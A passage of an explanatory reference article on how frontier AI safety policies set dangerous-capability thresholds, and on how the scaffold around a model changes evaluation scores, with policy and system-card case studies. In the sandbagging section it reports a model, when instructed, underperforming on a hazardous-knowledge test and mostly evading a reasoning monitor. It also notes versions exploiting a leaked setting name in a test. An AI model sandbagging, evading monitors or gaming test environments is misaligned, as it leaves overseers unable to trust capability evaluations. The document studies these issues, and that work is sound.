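# Scaffold dependence and measurement invariance in dangerous capability thresholds

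## What are a capability threshold, a scaffold and elicitation?

In frontier safety policies, developers of the most advanced AI models commit to adding safeguards when a model gains certain dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, described in words in the policy, that calls for stronger safeguards. Tests help determine whether a model has reached it.

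Here, "model" means the trained network alone, at a stated reasoning setting (roughly, how long it works on a problem before answering). In many of these tests, the model runs inside a scaffold, which is the surrounding software, consisting of standing instructions, tools, memory, and a control loop that carries the work from one step to the next. "Harness", common in titles and among engineers, means the same thing. A model running in a particular scaffold is called a system, and the test score applies to the whole system.

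Results from a coding test show why the distinction matters. The public part of SWE-bench Pro contains 731 bug fixes and feature requests from real software projects. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 45.9% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold that Scale Labs used for many models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares that score with 55.4% for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If a developer had set a warning line at 50% in advance, Opus 4.5 would have crossed it in Claude Code but not in SWE-Agent.

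The 50% line is invented, and SWE-bench Pro tests coding skill, not danger. The 55.4% is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues took it from the March 2026 edition of Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a leaderboard page by a company that sells a search tool for coding agents. A chart by Quesma (2026) marks the same figure as self-reported. Joobandi (2026), in *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*, reports that a fresh run of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on the 731 tasks scored 49.75%, about two tasks short of half. Joobandi's employer sells a competing scaffold, Auggie, which won that comparison. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit with no scaffold to sell, reports a score of 51.4% for Opus 4.5 in Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line.

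| Source of the figure | Scaffold | Score of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale Labs | SWE-Agent | 45.9% |
| Joobandi | Claude Code | 49.8% |
| Joobandi | Cursor | 50.2% |
| CAIS | Terminus-2 | 51.4% |
| Joobandi | Auggie | 51.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code | 55.4% |

Scale Labs reports a margin of 3.6 points on its result, so 50% is just above the top of its range, and the four scores in the middle of the table are hard to place confidently above or below 50%. Even without the 55.4% score, some scores are above 50% and others are below it. Two runs listed under one product name, such as the two Claude Code rows, may not be the same test, because the name covers many versions and settings.

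The case is already out of date as a measure of coding. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* show a later model, Opus 5, at 99.4% on a revised version of the test. OpenAI had recommended the original version but withdrew the recommendation after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

### One task, step by step

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* contains a small, made-up task in which the system has to fix a program that lets people log in with an empty password field. The example run below uses settings from real tests to show what the evaluator (the developer's own team or an outside body) has to choose.

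1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the task description, the standing instructions and a list of tools, for instance one to read a file, one to edit it and one to run the program's tests. The evaluator writes the instructions and picks the tools. Terminus-2 has only the command line, whereas Auggie comes with a searchable index of the whole codebase.

2. The model produces text. Part of it may be a tool call, a request in a fixed format to open the file with the login code. The scaffold must sort the text into a final answer, a valid call or a malformed one. What format to demand is the evaluator's choice, and so is whether a malformed call earns a second try or simply costs a turn.

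3. The scaffold executes the call on an isolated computer. Here the evaluator decides what the computer contains and what it can reach. CAIS gives each task 8 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, blocks the code-hosting site GitHub, and hides the project's version history, because a system with an open command line could otherwise look up the official repair.

4. The scaffold feeds the output back, in this case the contents of the login file. It can pass on everything or cut long output down, and it can add an error message or a warning that the last three steps were identical. All of that is up to the evaluator.

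5. After many rounds the history no longer fits into the amount of text that the model can take in at once, and the scaffold has to trim or summarise it. For their own experiment Zhang and colleagues built one scaffold that never compresses the history and another that keeps the parts relevant to the task. If the trimming drops the line with the faulty password check, the model has to find it again.

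6. The loop returns to step 2 until the system submits its repair or hits a limit. Scale Labs allowed most models 250 turns at any cost and stopped some at 50. CAIS stops after 100 minutes. For a different set of tasks, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) records a budget of 8 million tokens (word fragments) for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-5, whichever scaffold they ran in, and concedes that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex may have needed more.

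7. A grading program scores the result. On SWE-bench Pro a repair counts only if the tests that failed on the old code now pass and the tests that passed before still do. The final score is the share of tasks that the system resolved. The evaluator picks the tests, the number of attempts at each task and the rule for combining them.

The combining rule in step 7 can greatly change the result. If a system succeeds in 75% of attempts and makes three independent attempts, the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A company that wants reliable customer service would use the first figure, while an evaluator worried about an attacker who has time to try repeatedly would use the second.

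Step 5 is why the scaffold affects what the model can do. The network keeps no memory of the task between calls. Zhang and colleagues write the full state of the run at step *t* as *s*ₜ and the part that the scaffold shows the model as *c*(*s*ₜ). The model's next action depends only on *c*(*s*ₜ), so even a highly capable model cannot use information about the run that the scaffold leaves out.

Several sources therefore treat the model and scaffold together as the thing under test. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent as a model plus a harness and divide the harness into six jobs: observation, context, control, action, state, and verification. A notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, describes agent systems as at least one generative model together with "scaffolding software that equips the model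 with tools". Zhang and colleagues write the score of model *M* in scaffold *H* as *B*(*M*, *H*).

### Elicitation and two kinds of score

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. An evaluator can elicit more by improving the scaffold, the prompt or the tools, or by using more computing power on each task. Fine-tuning, which is further training, also counts as elicitation, although it changes the network itself.

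Elicitation is necessary because a model can fail a task for more than one reason. METR describes a task that allows a limited number of queries to a function. In several runs, Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, used most of its queries in an automated script that did not print the results, so it got no information from them. The model may have been unable to solve the task anyway, or one more sentence in the prompt may have been enough, but the score is the same in either case. Anthropic gives related advice about its own tests, which is that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, a broken task is the more likely cause.

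The main worry for a safety test is that it will underestimate what the model can do. After release, users can put the model into scaffolds that the evaluator never tried, and some will put in more effort than the evaluator did. The elicitation gap is the difference between the evaluator's measured score and the score that better elicitation would reach. If the 55.4% for Opus 4.5 holds, the run by Scale Labs had a gap of at least 9.5 points. The gap could be larger, because somebody may yet build a better scaffold than Claude Code. An evaluator who has only the lower score cannot tell from it how large the gap is.

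Evaluators can respond by reporting either a maximised score or a standardised score. A maximised score is the largest *B*(*M*, *H*) found among the setups tried in a search for good elicitation. A standardised score is *B*(*M*, *H\**), where *H\** is a scaffold with a fixed budget that the evaluator uses for every model. CAIS chose a uniform setup to compare models fairly, so its 51.4% is a standardised score. The 45.9% from Scale Labs is close to one, but the same leaderboard mixes two scaffolds and two turn limits. The 55.4% is closer to a maximised score because Claude Code comes from the model's own developer, although a tuned product does not prove that anyone searched for the best setup.

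Two evaluators can each standardise their tests and still get different results. Scale Labs and CAIS both set out to treat models alike, but they standardised on different scaffolds, so their results for Opus 4.5 fall on opposite sides of the hypothetical 50% threshold.

### From a possible harm to a decision

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone do serious harm, or could do it with little human help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous only when it weakens something that stands between a particular actor and a particular harm. CSIS compares the point at which the harm becomes feasible to a gate, and the actor's money, materials and know-how to a ladder that a model can extend. A model can explain how to enrich uranium,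 for example, but cannot supply the centrifuges, so the same explanation matters more to a state with a nuclear industry than to a lone amateur.

The tests themselves are often quite ordinary to look at. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, catalogues examples from the three fields that come up most often here:

- In biology, WMDP contains multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Its 3,668 questions also cover chemistry and cybersecurity.
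- In cybersecurity, CyBench sets 40 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the system must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden string of text.
- In automated AI research, PaperBench requires the system to reproduce the results of published machine-learning papers, and graders mark the work against a detailed rubric. The fear behind it is that AI which does AI research could speed up progress beyond the pace at which people can build safeguards.

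A model needs hardly any scaffold to answer a multiple-choice question. But breaking into a system or reproducing a paper takes all seven steps above, so for tasks like these the chapter counts the model and scaffold together as the test subject.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to determine whether a system is safe to deploy, and OpenAI writes that accurate measurement matters for decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety policy. To connect scores to such decisions, developers often set a cutoff in advance, a test score that they treat as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Crossing the cutoff may lead to further tests, or directly to safeguards such as filters on harmful requests, tighter security around the model's files, or release to selected customers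 only.

To decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, a developer starts with a possible harm, describes a capability threshold in words, chooses tasks and a scaffold to test for it, and compares the score with a cutoff. Suppose a developer fears that an unskilled person could use a model to shut down a hospital's computers. Its policy requires stronger safeguards once a model lets someone without training break into a defended network. Its evaluators choose 40 capture-the-flag exercises as a stand-in for such an attack, and put the model into a scaffold with a command line and a limit of 50 turns. The system solves 18 exercises, or 45%. This is below the cutoff of 50%, so the developer releases the model with its usual safeguards. Then a colleague raises the limit to 250 turns, and the system solves 22 exercises, or 55%. The model and the policy are the same, but the model now needs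 stronger safeguards because its score is above the cutoff.

Any step in this chain can be weak. Capture-the-flag exercises may resemble real attacks poorly, and 50% may be the wrong cutoff even if every earlier step is sound. The scaffold poses a particular problem because it changes the score, while the written threshold is usually about the model. A 50% cutoff looks like the same rule in a 50-turn scaffold as in a 250-turn one, but it sets a different standard in each. The standard would be the same only if the test had what psychometricians call measurement invariance, meaning that equal underlying ability gives the same distribution of scores under every test condition.

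## What do frontier safety policies say a threshold measures?

Checking for measurement invariance requires first knowing what the capability belongs to. A safety policy could set its threshold for a model, for a system, or for an effect in the world, such as amateurs doing what only experts could do before. A new scaffold changes the system but not the model. Whether it changes the effect depends on who uses it and what they could already do.

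OpenAI and Anthropic set out their thresholds in voluntary policies, which they revise often. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated April 15, 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18, 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026 and is the ninth version since September 2023.

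Laws and official codes now also set requirements. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

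### Models, systems and effects

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it opens up a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has four thresholds, none specifically about cyberattacks.

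The table paraphrases most of these thresholds. The last column is an interpretation, since neither company sorts its thresholds this way.

| Threshold | What has to be true | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | The model gives novices meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Effect on a user |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or completes the whole production cycle when connected to tools and equipment | Effect on a user, or a system |
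| OpenAI, cyber, High | The model removes bottlenecks that keep cyber operations small | Effect on attackers |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | A "tool-augmented model" finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems on its own, or a model carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | System |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | Effect on a company |
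| Anthropic, known weapons | AI systems significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Effect on a user |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI | AI systems have enough access, autonomy and trust that they could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a catastrophe | System and its use |
| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace all of the company's research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Model, or effect on a field |

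OpenAI defines capability thresholds by what an "AI system" might do or help someone do, but most of the individual thresholds begin with "the model". The phrase "tool-augmented model" appears only in the first half of the Critical cyber threshold. The second half, about new kinds of attack, uses only "model", but it must also refer to a model with a scaffold, because a model needs one to carry out an attack from start to finish.

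OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced that a model had reached this threshold for the first time, drops the words "tool-augmented" from the first half too. It still says that the model, GPT-6 Astra, could do these things "with the right tools and access". Neither wording specifies which tools. They could be those in an ordinary coding product or those a well-funded attack team would build for itself.

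Several other thresholds depend on what people can do with the model's help. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, depends on how much further a novice gets with the model than with the tools available in 2021. A scaffold that doubles the model's score on laboratory questions might not help the novice if the remaining obstacle is skill with the equipment. A small change that makes the answers easier to follow, however, might help the novice a great deal without changing any score.

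Anthropic's policy goes further by including how a model is used. Its list is headed "Capability or usage threshold", and the threshold on misaligned AI concerns systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could therefore cross that threshold by giving a model it has had for months more access to such assets.

The threshold for automated research depends even more on circumstances. It is crossed if either of two conditions is met. The first is that Anthropic's models could fully replace its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to advance twice as fast as they would without significant AI contributions, and twice as fast as the fastest extended progress on record from before such contributions. For the second condition, it must also be plausible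 that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much, so that overall progress stays constant. The same model in the same scaffold can therefore cross the threshold in one year but not in another. Benchmarks can help predict a change in the pace of progress, but no score on a set of tasks measures it.

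### OpenAI's standard: what an attacker could get out of the model

OpenAI gives a more definite target for testing. Its evaluations should approximate everything that the attacker in its threat model (its account of who could do what harm, and how) could extract from the model it plans to release. Evaluators should use the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses for safety reasons, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), the tests should include fine-tuning, because attackers could also fine-tune the model.

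In the terms used earlier, this calls for a maximised score, though one limited to what a particular attacker could achieve. The scaffold is therefore part of what OpenAI measures, and the result depends on the date and the release plan. The attacker could extract more from the same network if somebody published a better scaffold next month, or if OpenAI released the weights and so made fine-tuning possible. The best score under any scaffold is close to what evaluators are meant to estimate under the policy, though whether it can define a capability is a separate question.

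OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and other elicitation techniques keep improving. It promises to watch for new techniques and to reassess its evaluations "as needed", but gives no timetable.

OpenAI uses two kinds of evaluation to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests, each with a cutoff that OpenAI calls an indicative threshold. "Deep dives" are slower and more expensive, and include laboratory studies, attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and assessments by outside evaluators. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, which can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for more research. OpenAI calls this determination a "holistic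 judgment", based on factors such as how robust the test methods were. The group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the decision.

A cutoff in this scheme serves as a warning. The policy doesn't require the group to classify a model above the cutoff as High or a model below it as safe. The group can therefore correct for a weak scaffold by discounting a low score that resulted from poor elicitation. This also makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, because two groups could reach different conclusions from the same scores without breaking the policy.

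The policy also determines when to test again, because it applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, any agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do (even one for internal use only), and any incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The policy also covers significant changes to how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

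A scaffold that OpenAI releases can therefore require new tests, even though the network has not changed. A scaffold from an outside company or an attacker is not an OpenAI deployment, so in those cases OpenAI promises only to monitor and reassess. This leaves a gap, because the attackers of most concern in the threat model may never use OpenAI's own software.

### Anthropic's change from an elicitation standard to an argued case

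The first version of Anthropic's policy specified that elicitation should use 1% of compute, and it set a sixfold safety buffer between the models tested and the level of concern. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024, explaining that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet confidently predict the right size of the buffer. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that a review the same month found some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

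A standard based on what attackers could achieve replaced the 1% rule. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) let the company keep its existing safeguards only if it showed that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. For elicitation, it had to show that researchers, "given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers", could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. They had to test versions without safety training, on the assumption that attackers might bypass it or steal the weights. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At minimum, they would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

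The 2025 version also allowed for progress in scaffolds after the test. Anthropic had to show that a model would stay below the threshold unless there were surprising advances in "widely accessible" techniques, meaning those within reach of a moderately resourced group. Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, including better prompts and scaffolds, called for a new comprehensive assessment of an existing model. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no way to measure the improvements directly. A fixed interval is crude, since a scaffold can improve a lot in one month and hardly at all in the next five, but it did not depend on anyone noticing a better scaffold.

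Version 3.4 has no equivalent elicitation standard. Anthropic writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. For each threshold, it instead recommends that a developer make a strong argument that catastrophic harm is unlikely, but it doesn't specify how. Anthropic commits to putting significant effort into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to documenting the results in Risk Reports every three to six months. These reports cover all of its publicly available models, so they give Anthropic a regular opportunity to account for new scaffolds, but the policy doesn't require new elicitation for each report.

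The change is reasonable because a test fixed in 2025 can be useless by 2026, and a company that must still run it wastes its evaluators' time. But under the older standard, an outsider could ask specifically whether Anthropic had tried as hard as a realistic attacker would. Now a critic has to judge the elicitation from whatever the company chooses to describe. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem, writing that one developer's view of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate.

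### Ruling a capability out and showing it

Both companies' policies involve showing that a model has a capability and ruling it out, two tasks that need very different evidence. Let *S* be all the combinations of scaffold and budget that the attacker in the threat model could put together, and let *c* be the level of performance that would count as dangerous. In the previous section's notation, the model *M* has reached the threshold if *B*(*M*, *H*) is at least *c* for at least one setup *H* in *S*.

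An evaluator needs only one such setup to show the capability, but has to know that none exists to rule it out. Evaluators can try only some of the setups in *S*, so their best result is a lower bound on the best result in all of *S*. Suppose *c* is 50% and an evaluator tries four scaffolds, which score 22%, 31%, 35% and 38%. A fifth might still reach 50%. If one of the four had scored 55%, that would have shown the capability regardless of the other three scores.

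A success can still mislead if the model saw the answers during training, if the tasks are easier than the real thing, or if no attacker could obtain the setup, for instance because it uses a version of the model that never leaves the company. These problems concern the validity of the test. A better scaffold could always overturn a failure, but not a genuine success.

One way around the problem is to test something easier. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could rule out both of its thresholds for AI research by showing that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take 2 to 8 hours. A model that fails at these could hardly replace a researcher. Because the tasks are much easier than a researcher's job, the elicitation only has to be good enough to show that the model can't do them. However, the test can no longer rule out the thresholds once models pass it. In February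 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of the two thresholds, but added that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Refusals and deliberate failure also make it harder to rule out a capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether the model could hide *sandbagging*, which means underperforming on purpose. When evaluators told Astra to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had sandbagged. Astra was following instructions, so the result does not show that it sandbags on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it would probably not catch sandbagging reliably, which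 makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability.

This leaves cases in which a developer can neither show a capability nor rule it out. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the default in such cases was to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI similarly treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and notes that laboratory studies with human participants may later change that conclusion. A rating of "High" can therefore mean either that evaluators saw the capability or only that they could not rule it out. The safeguards may be the same in both cases, but only the first is a finding about what the model can do.

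### How OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra was Critical

Astra went from one of these positions to the other in less than four weeks. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, citing internal evaluations from the preceding days and expert assessments. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On September 1, OpenAI wrote that Astra met the threshold.

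The first announcement led OpenAI to tighten security around the model, monitor every use of it as an agent, and pause internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI did this without waiting for proof, which is how a precautionary threshold should work. The later finding therefore mattered less for whether to add safeguards than for what OpenAI could truthfully say about the model.

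Some of the evidence came from benchmarks such as ExploitBench, which tests whether a system can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. The scoring takes the attacker's point of view, in that a system gets five attempts at each flaw and one complete success earns full marks. OpenAI had also changed the scoring and the software that runs the test since its previous system card, which it says raised scores slightly.

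OpenAI treats the 100% with caution because Astra may have learned about these flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it recalled instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra's highest success rate was 31.5%. Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have learned about in training. Those two discoveries are better evidence of what the model can do than the perfect score.

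OpenAI obtained the scores it published on September 1 by testing Astra with Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives vetted security professionals a version with fewer refusals. OpenAI notes that this is not the default setting. One test of useful defensive work included writing small demonstrations that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of those demonstrations under its normal safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, so an evaluator with only the public product would have seen almost none of this capability. OpenAI was right to use the less restricted version for its threshold decision, because safeguards can fail and the threshold concerns the capability behind them, but the 92% does not show what an ordinary customer can get.

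#### The expert-led tests

The strongest evidence came from laboratory tests in which OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and well protected. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

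OpenAI reports that Astra ran in the "standard Codex harness", its ordinary coding scaffold, at a reasoning setting called Ultra. Astra had web access, the target's source code, common research tools, and up to 64 subagents, which are additional running instances to which it could delegate parts of the work. The browser attack first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some of its normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The attack on the operating system took at most 12 hours.

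The policy calls for the best available scaffolds, and OpenAI does not claim that standard Codex is the best for this purpose. That hardly matters here, because if an ordinary scaffold is enough to produce a success, a better one can only strengthen the evidence. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound and writes that other scaffolds, longer runs or fine-tuning might reveal more capability.

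Irregular, an outside security company that evaluates AI models, saw less dramatic results. It gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the successes involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. In a separate test of ten long attack scenarios, Astra solved nine at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average.

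The two sets of findings are hard to compare. Irregular tested without access to the public internet, whereas OpenAI's experts allowed web access. OpenAI does not state which scaffold Irregular used, how long the runs lasted or whether Astra could call on subagents. The targets also differed, and the testers may have meant different things by "hardened". The published account doesn't show whether the disagreement comes from the scaffold, the budget, the targets or the definition.

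The threshold requires a model to be able to break "many" hardened systems, with flaws of every level of severity. OpenAI's experts report clear successes against two such targets. The previously unknown flaws found in the benchmark and in Irregular's tests add support, though Irregular's targets were not fully hardened. Deciding whether the model meets the threshold therefore requires an inference about how it would do against other systems. That inference is reasonable because the two targets were very different pieces of software, but none of the scores establish it.

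The threshold's second condition is that the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal, and meeting either condition is enough. OpenAI's announcement does not specify which one Astra met, but its plain-language summary, about finding flaws and exploiting them without guidance, closely matches the first.

#### How much did a cutoff matter?

Test cutoffs apparently mattered very little in the cyber decision. OpenAI mentions no cutoff for the Critical level in its written discussion of the cyber tests. It had retired two older tests, which it used for the High level, because models were scoring close to the maximum. OpenAI based its argument for Critical on a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, the discovery of previously unknown flaws, and the two demonstrations by experts. The benchmark results prompted a closer look, and the experts then provided the example needed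 to show Critical capability.

OpenAI does publish its cutoffs for biology. It tests for the High level with four sets of questions about problems in laboratory work. For three of the sets, the cutoff is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For the fourth, which covers tacit knowledge that people normally pick up only through experience, the cutoff is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

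| Test for the High level in biology | Cutoff | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI reports that Astra scored above the cutoff on three of the four tests, but on raw scores it did so on only two. The third was the tacit knowledge test, where Astra declined many of the questions. OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer to avoid underestimating the model, which raised the score by almost 27 points and put it above the cutoff. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but it is one only for this test in this setup. The adjustment does not account for questions that Astra got wrong but might have answered correctly with a better scaffold.

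The number of cutoffs a model crosses does not determine its rating either. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September, each crossed two of the four cutoffs in the published scores. Sol missed a third, scoring 79.2% against a cutoff of 80%. OpenAI treated both models as High in biology, the same rating it gave their predecessors.

For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four newer tests that require predictions about experimental data. Astra stayed below all four cutoffs, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical. The exact cutoff matters more when a test is used to rule out a capability level, as it was here. OpenAI admits that three of the four cutoffs were difficult to set. It chose those three using internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to change them as it learns more. On the same three tests, it also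 ran a version of Astra trained not to refuse, and published both sets of results. The two versions scored similarly and neither reached a cutoff, so refusals probably do not explain the low scores, though weak scaffolds still could.

A test environment can easily spoil a result by giving away part of the answer, as happened in a test that OpenAI was about to retire. The system had to pick out working proteins from sets of five candidates, without being told that each set contained exactly one. Some intermediate versions of Astra worked this out from the name of a setting on the test computer, which included the phrase "single_true".

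#### The models that OpenAI rated below Critical

OpenAI judged GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to be High but below Critical in cybersecurity. It relied on its automated tests, in which Luna did worse than Sol and Sol did much worse than Astra.

| Cyber test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 81.7% |
| ExploitBench with recent flaws | 31.5% | 5.5% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding flaws in browser engines) | 85.4% | 66.3% |
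| Sandbox Bench (breaking out of restricted environments) | 45.5% | 4.5% |

Sol's results were broadly similar to those of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already rated as High. The reasoning seems to be that if a model is below the threshold, another model that performs no better is also below it. Testing both models with the same setup helps this comparison, because a weak scaffold then holds both back. The comparison still assumes that the scaffold holds them back equally and that the earlier rating was correct.

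Even the ranking of two models can depend on the token budget. On ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into attacks, GPT-6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at about the same number of tokens. But GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum score, 30.3% against 22.1%, by using far more tokens.

OpenAI had experts run Astra for many hours with up to 64 subagents to show that it was Critical, but reports only automated tests to support its conclusion that Sol was not. The negative conclusion needs more elicitation, because it covers every setup an attacker might use. The gap between the two models is wide enough to make OpenAI's conclusion plausible, and experts' time is limited. Still, nobody outside the company can tell what Sol would have done in the setup in which Astra succeeded.

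#### One model in a new scaffold

At the end of September, OpenAI launched "dots", permanently running agents that all use Astra in a different scaffold. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can follow up on tasks by email and text message, and often delegates work to subagents. A new setting controls how long a dot keeps working. In the terms of this reference, a dot is a new system built on the same model.

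OpenAI did consider that a scaffold might change how the model behaves and how well the safeguards work, since it compared the new scaffold, dots, with Codex on both. Severe misbehaviour in simulated workplaces was about equally rare in the two scaffolds, at 0.84% of cases for dots. The safeguards blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and simulated attacks in both. They blocked 87.5% of the most dangerous cyber requests in dots and 85% in the comparison setup.

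It reports no such comparison for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rates dots High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity because Astra has those ratings, and it cites Astra's test results as support. The cybersecurity rating cannot be too low, since Critical is the highest level. In biology, Astra was below the Critical cutoffs in the setups that OpenAI tried, but an agent that can work for much longer might do better. The policy calls for new tests only if a deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a further threshold, so OpenAI may have judged that dots had none. By giving dots the same ratings as Astra, OpenAI treated the capability level as a property of the model, although the cybersecurity threshold that Astra crossed was originally written for a model with tools.

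## How much does a score change when only the scaffold changes?

When OpenAI gave dots the same ratings as Astra, it assumed that the new scaffold did not change the model's capability level. Whether that assumption is safe depends on how much scores change when only the scaffold changes. Several groups tested this in 2026, with very different results. In one study, a model's score differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds. In another, most differences were within 5 points, and changing the scaffold altered about as many task results as rerunning the test with the same scaffold.

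### Large differences

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that calls for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the predictions in advance and planned three attempts at every question in each of three scaffolds:

- ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and decides what to do next.
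- In planner-actor-rater, the same model plays three roles. It writes a plan, carries it out with tools, and then checks the answer and can send it back for more work.
- In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without any tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

The table gives the share of correct answers on the 86 harder questions (GAIA's Level 2), calculated from Starace's counts. It leaves out runs affected by a software fault.

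| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Widest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 |
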